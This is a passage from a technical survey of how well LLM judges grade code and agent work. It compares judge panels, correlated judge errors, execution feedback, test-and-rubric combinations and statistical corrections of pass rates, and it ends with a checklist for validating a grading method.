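The largest gains mostly come from giving a grader information it lacked, such as what a program does when it runs. Combining several LLM graders usually helps less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Some other methods raise agreement without making any verdict more accurate.

### Panels

*SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find and fix flaws in proposed changes to large software projects. A panel of three LLMs gives nine verdicts on each criterion, three from each model. To check the panel, two people separately graded 852 criteria.

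| Grader | Agreement with reviewer 1 | Agreement with reviewer 2 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LLM verdict, on average | 91.3% | 88.5% | 0.74 (average) |
| Majority of nine | 92.4% | 89.7% | 0.80 and 0.74 |
| The other reviewer | 89.6% | 89.6% | 0.75 |

The panel's agreement with each reviewer was just over one percentage point higher than a single verdict's. Its average kappa is 0.77, a gain of about 0.03. The reviewers disagreed with each other on 89 criteria, so no grader could match them on more than 94.8% of criteria on average, which left little room to improve.

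A panel doesn't always beat its best member. In the study of replies to users with signs of psychosis, the three LLM judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 with the human consensus. Their majority vote reached 0.74, above the judges' average of 0.66 but no better than the best judge. The panel that graded research plans for Goel and colleagues also did worse than GPT-5 alone.

Weak judges can make a panel's majority vote less accurate than its best judge, even if all the judges make their errors independently. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if one is right 90% of the time and the other two only 70%, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is less often than the best judge alone.

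He et al. tested two more elaborate panels, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, in which several LLM agents judge software together. Neither consistently agreed with people more than the original single judges did.

### Why shared errors limit voting

If judges make the same mistakes, a vote can't correct them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine LLMs from seven developers. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

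**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)**

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. The first five judges already provided about 2.0. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Better methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

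Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since the 100 people disagreed with each other on some items in the sample. But the effective number of votes was also 2.0 on pairs from RewardBench.

A panel's split votes can still show which items need human review. The panel's 319 unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with only 63% for the 681 split verdicts. Reviewing only the split items would still miss 29 errors among the unanimous verdicts.

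Judges of different design can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares LLMs with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The study checked how three LLM judges had scored 84 of the items on graded scales where Jev made its most confident errors. They gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The human raters had disagreed about most of these items, so some of the reference labels may be debatable.

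This overlap limits the accuracy gains from cascades, in which a cheap judge grades everything and passes its least confident verdicts to a stronger judge. Cascades that started with Jev and used fast, low-priced LLMs as the second stage beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the confidence threshold was chosen on the test data. Cascades are more useful for saving money, since on seven of nine datasets one matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost.

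### When most judges are too lenient

A majority vote keeps any bias that most of its members share. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 LLMs check feedback that other LLMs had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

The team used these verdicts to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. For six models with human labels, the majority vote's largest error was 4.8 percentage points. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected cut that error to 2.8 points. A regression that estimated each judge's error rates from human labels on other models' feedback cut it to 1.2 points.

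The four-vote veto estimated the overall share of valid feedback well, but it missed most of the invalid feedback. It accepted 95.5% of valid feedback and rejected only 30.9% of invalid feedback. With 92.5% of the feedback valid, it would accept 93.5% of all feedback, because the valid feedback it rejects nearly offsets the invalid feedback it accepts. That is close enough for comparing models, but a student would still receive more than two thirds of the invalid comments. The threshold of four also came from the human-labelled data, so it might not work as well elsewhere.

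### Comparing two outputs criterion by criterion

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) combines rubrics with pairwise judging. An LLM writes criteria for the task, and the judge decides which output is better on each one, with ties allowed. For the median function, the judge would decide which version handles an empty list better, not whether each version handles it. The method splits tied criteria into narrower ones, drops any verdict that changes when the outputs swap places, and gives the remaining verdicts to a final judge.

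The method also uses guidance written by an LLM, which compares the judge's past choices with human votes and describes what people cared about that the judge missed. Li and colleagues tested the method on 3,785 pairs of programs with human votes, using Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge.

| Method | Matches the human vote |
|---|---|
| Scoring each output alone on generated criteria (best of five methods) | 55.0% |
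| Plain pairwise judge, no criteria | 60.4% |
| Comparing the outputs on each criterion | 61.8% |
| … and splitting tied criteria | 62.2% |
| … and adding general guidance | 63.6% |
| … and dropping order-dependent verdicts | 64.6% |
| … and adding guidance for each type of task | 66.3% |
| Plain pairwise judge with both kinds of guidance | 64.4% |

Comparing outputs on each criterion beats scoring each output alone by 6.8 points, but it beats a plain pairwise judge by only 1.4 points, which is close to the margin of error. Guidance explains most of the full method's advantage over the plain judge, since adding it to the plain judge, without any criteria, raised the result by 4.0 points. A team with a few hundred human votes could try guidance first because it is much simpler to add.

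### Letting the judge see what the code does

The votes in that test came from *BigCodeArena* (2025), a site where people compare two programs after running them. Its developers tested 15 LLM judges on about 4,700 votes, once with only the code and once with execution results such as error messages and screenshots. A judge could choose either program or a tie.

| Judge | Code only | With execution results |
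|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved. The two that got worse were both InternVL3 models, so a team should check that its judge can use the extra material. The gains were largest on visual tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, improved by 16.8 points on diagrams and 5.9 on problem solving. These models are now old, and current judges may gain less if they can work out more from the code alone.

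A judge can also run its own checks. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, 2026) built Gandalf, a judge that works on a copy of an agent's files. It can open a spreadsheet and inspect the formulas, which may disappear when software converts the file to text. The team compared Gandalf with three other judges on 2,464 criteria from investment-banking tasks. Two bankers labelled each criterion, with a kappa of 0.82, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels.

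The measure was the F1 score for "not met" verdicts. With Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, Gandalf scored 0.864 and the best rival scored 0.852. That difference is too small to mean much, but Gandalf ran at a fifth of the cost. With GPT-5.4 models, Gandalf led by more than 0.12. Gandalf also received written advice about banking conventions, so access to the files may not explain its whole lead.

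An LLM that sees execution results still can't replace good tests. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a small coding model on unit-test labels for individual functions. When GPT-5.4 mini labeled the functions without running the code, it agreed with the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones. Overall agreement was 73.2% (a kappa of about 0.46). The model trained on the LLM's labels performed worse than the one trained on the test labels.

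### Repairing tests

Yu and colleagues measured how stronger tests changed benchmark scores, but not whether those tests agreed more with LLM judges. Farrag's study of code review provides some evidence that correcting labels can raise agreement, since judges then rejected far fewer of the programs labeled correct.

Repairing tests doesn't always raise agreement. In the earlier example, where a judge and the tests were each right on 90% of outputs, correcting every test error would raise kappa from 0.64 to 0.80 if the judge's and tests' errors were independent. If they made the same errors, kappa would fall from 1.00 to 0.80, even though the tests' grades would be more accurate.

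### Combining tests with a rubric

Raghavendra and colleagues found that aggregating their rubric scores with scores from model-written tests could pick working patches better than either method alone. They plotted the result but didn't state the size of the gain.

Combining methods helps most when they make different errors. Suppose tests and a rubric each accept 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent and an output must pass both, the combination accepts only 4% of bad outputs, but it also accepts fewer good ones (81%). Balanced accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.885. If both methods make the same errors, the combination is no more accurate than either method alone.

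If a team adds test and rubric results together, good documentation can compensate for a wrong answer, as it did for output B on the median rubric. Requiring outputs to pass the tests first avoids this. B fails before anyone scores its documentation, while A passes but still loses rubric points for explaining nothing. However, an over-strict test would reject A too, regardless of its rubric score.

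### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

If a judge's error rates are known, a team can correct its average score without changing the judge. The formula given earlier, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978, is

**true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 70% of a model's outputs. The estimated share of correct outputs is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62. As a check, if 615 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the judge passes about 584 of them and 30% of the 385 incorrect ones, about 116, for a total of 700.

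This judge overrates any model whose true pass rate is below 86% and underrates any model above that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the crossover point as (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity), which here is 0.30/0.35.

The correction adds uncertainty, because people have to label a sample of outputs to estimate the judge's error rates. If x is the corrected rate, y the observed rate, n the number of judged outputs, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of correct and incorrect outputs in the labelled sample, the approximate 95% margin is

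**1.96 × √[ y(1 − y)/n + x² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − x)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ ] / (sens + spec − 1)**

With 1,000 judged outputs and 100 labels each for correct and incorrect outputs, the estimate is 0.62 ± 0.08. Judging more outputs could reduce the margin only to about 0.07, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels. In this example, incorrect outputs contribute more uncertainty than correct ones, so extra labels would help more on incorrect outputs.

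### When the correction fails

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula's margin of error assuming that the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't add up to 1. If they do, the judge's verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

The correction can also fail if a judge's error rates differ between models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 with Qwen 2.5 on exam questions, using Gemma 4 31B as the judge. The table shows estimates of Gemma 3's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the last two methods.

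| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Raw judge verdicts | −3.8 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with one model's error rates | −5.7 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Using one model's error rates for both models made the estimate worse than no correction, even on mathematics, where the two models had similar values of Youden's J. Two models can have the same J but different sensitivity and specificity.

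Prediction-powered inference starts from the share of correct outputs in a model's human-labelled sample. It then adjusts that share by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the outputs and its pass rate on the labelled ones. The fraction is smaller for weaker judges, so a useless judge does little harm to the estimate. However, each model needs its own labels.

The better method depends on what changes between the labelled sample and the new outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends the formula because it still works if the share of correct outputs changes, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. Fiedler prefers prediction-powered inference because a judge's error rates may differ between models, so the formula can fail if the labels come from another model. The regression used by Jain and colleagues also assumes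 stable error rates. It worked on their six models, but Fiedler's biology result shows that stable error rates can't be assumed.

Corrections may not carry over between tasks either. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied a related method that recalibrates a judge's scores. They tested it on 1,176 transfers from one task to another and found that the change in the judge's accuracy between tasks was a poor predictor of whether the recalibration would fail (correlation 0.25, interval −0.09 to 0.55).

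Even a perfect correction fixes only the average. It doesn't show which of the 700 passed outputs are wrong, so it can't help a system choose an answer for a user.

### Agreement without accuracy

Training a judge on the results of flawed tests makes it agree with those tests more, but also teaches it to accept the bugs they miss. Yu and colleagues' new tests rejected about a fifth of the solutions that had passed the original ones. A judge trained on the original results would have learned to pass many of those solutions, and its kappa would have risen partly because it repeated the tests' mistakes.

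Guidance based on human votes carries a similar risk. It makes a judge better at predicting votes, which is an improvement if the aim is to measure voters' preferences. But if voters favour attractive pages that don't work properly, the judge may learn to favour them too. *CriterAlign* reports better agreement with human votes, but didn't test whether the judge also became better at recognising correct code.

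Testing whether a remedy makes grades more accurate requires labels that weren't used to design it. For code, these could come from a stronger set of tests or from experts who haven't seen the earlier verdicts. If two graders agree more often but neither matches the new labels more often, the remedy has made them more consistent with each other without making them more accurate.

### Choosing and checking a method

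The choice of method depends mainly on whether a program can check the result and whether someone can state the requirements in advance.

| Task | Main method | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Code with exact requirements | Unit tests | Do different correct solutions pass, and do plausible wrong ones fail? |
| Reports or agent work with definite requirements | Met/not-met criteria, with access to the files | Sensitivity and specificity on outputs of the same kind and length |
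| Overall quality or taste | Pairwise judge, both orders | Agreement with the intended users, and the effects of order and length |
| Code that must work and be easy to maintain | Tests as a gate, then a rubric or pairwise judge | How often does the gate reject good code? |

A team can then check its choice as follows:

1. **Decide what the grades are for.** Comparing models needs accurate averages, while choosing or rewarding single outputs needs accurate verdicts.
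2. **Label real outputs from every model.** People should grade them without seeing any automatic verdicts, and two people should grade at least some of the same outputs. With 100 incorrect outputs, a specificity of 0.70 has a margin of about 9 points.
3. **Keep some labels back.** Use one part to revise prompts, criteria and thresholds, and the other to measure the result.
4. **Start with a single grader.** Add a panel, a cascade or extra guidance only if it beats the best single grader on the labels kept back, or saves enough money to justify the complexity.
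5. **Trace the remaining disagreements.** Repair faulty tests and unclear criteria before adjusting the judge to match them.
6. **Report enough to interpret the scores.** This includes the table of counts, kappa, and each model's sensitivity and specificity with intervals. Fiedler also recommends stating whether scores are raw or corrected and where the labels came from. If the judge is weak or its error rates vary between models, the team should make a more cautious claim, not pick the estimate it likes best.
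7. **Repeat the check after a change.** A new judge, prompt, model or type of output can change the error rates, so it needs a fresh labelled sample.
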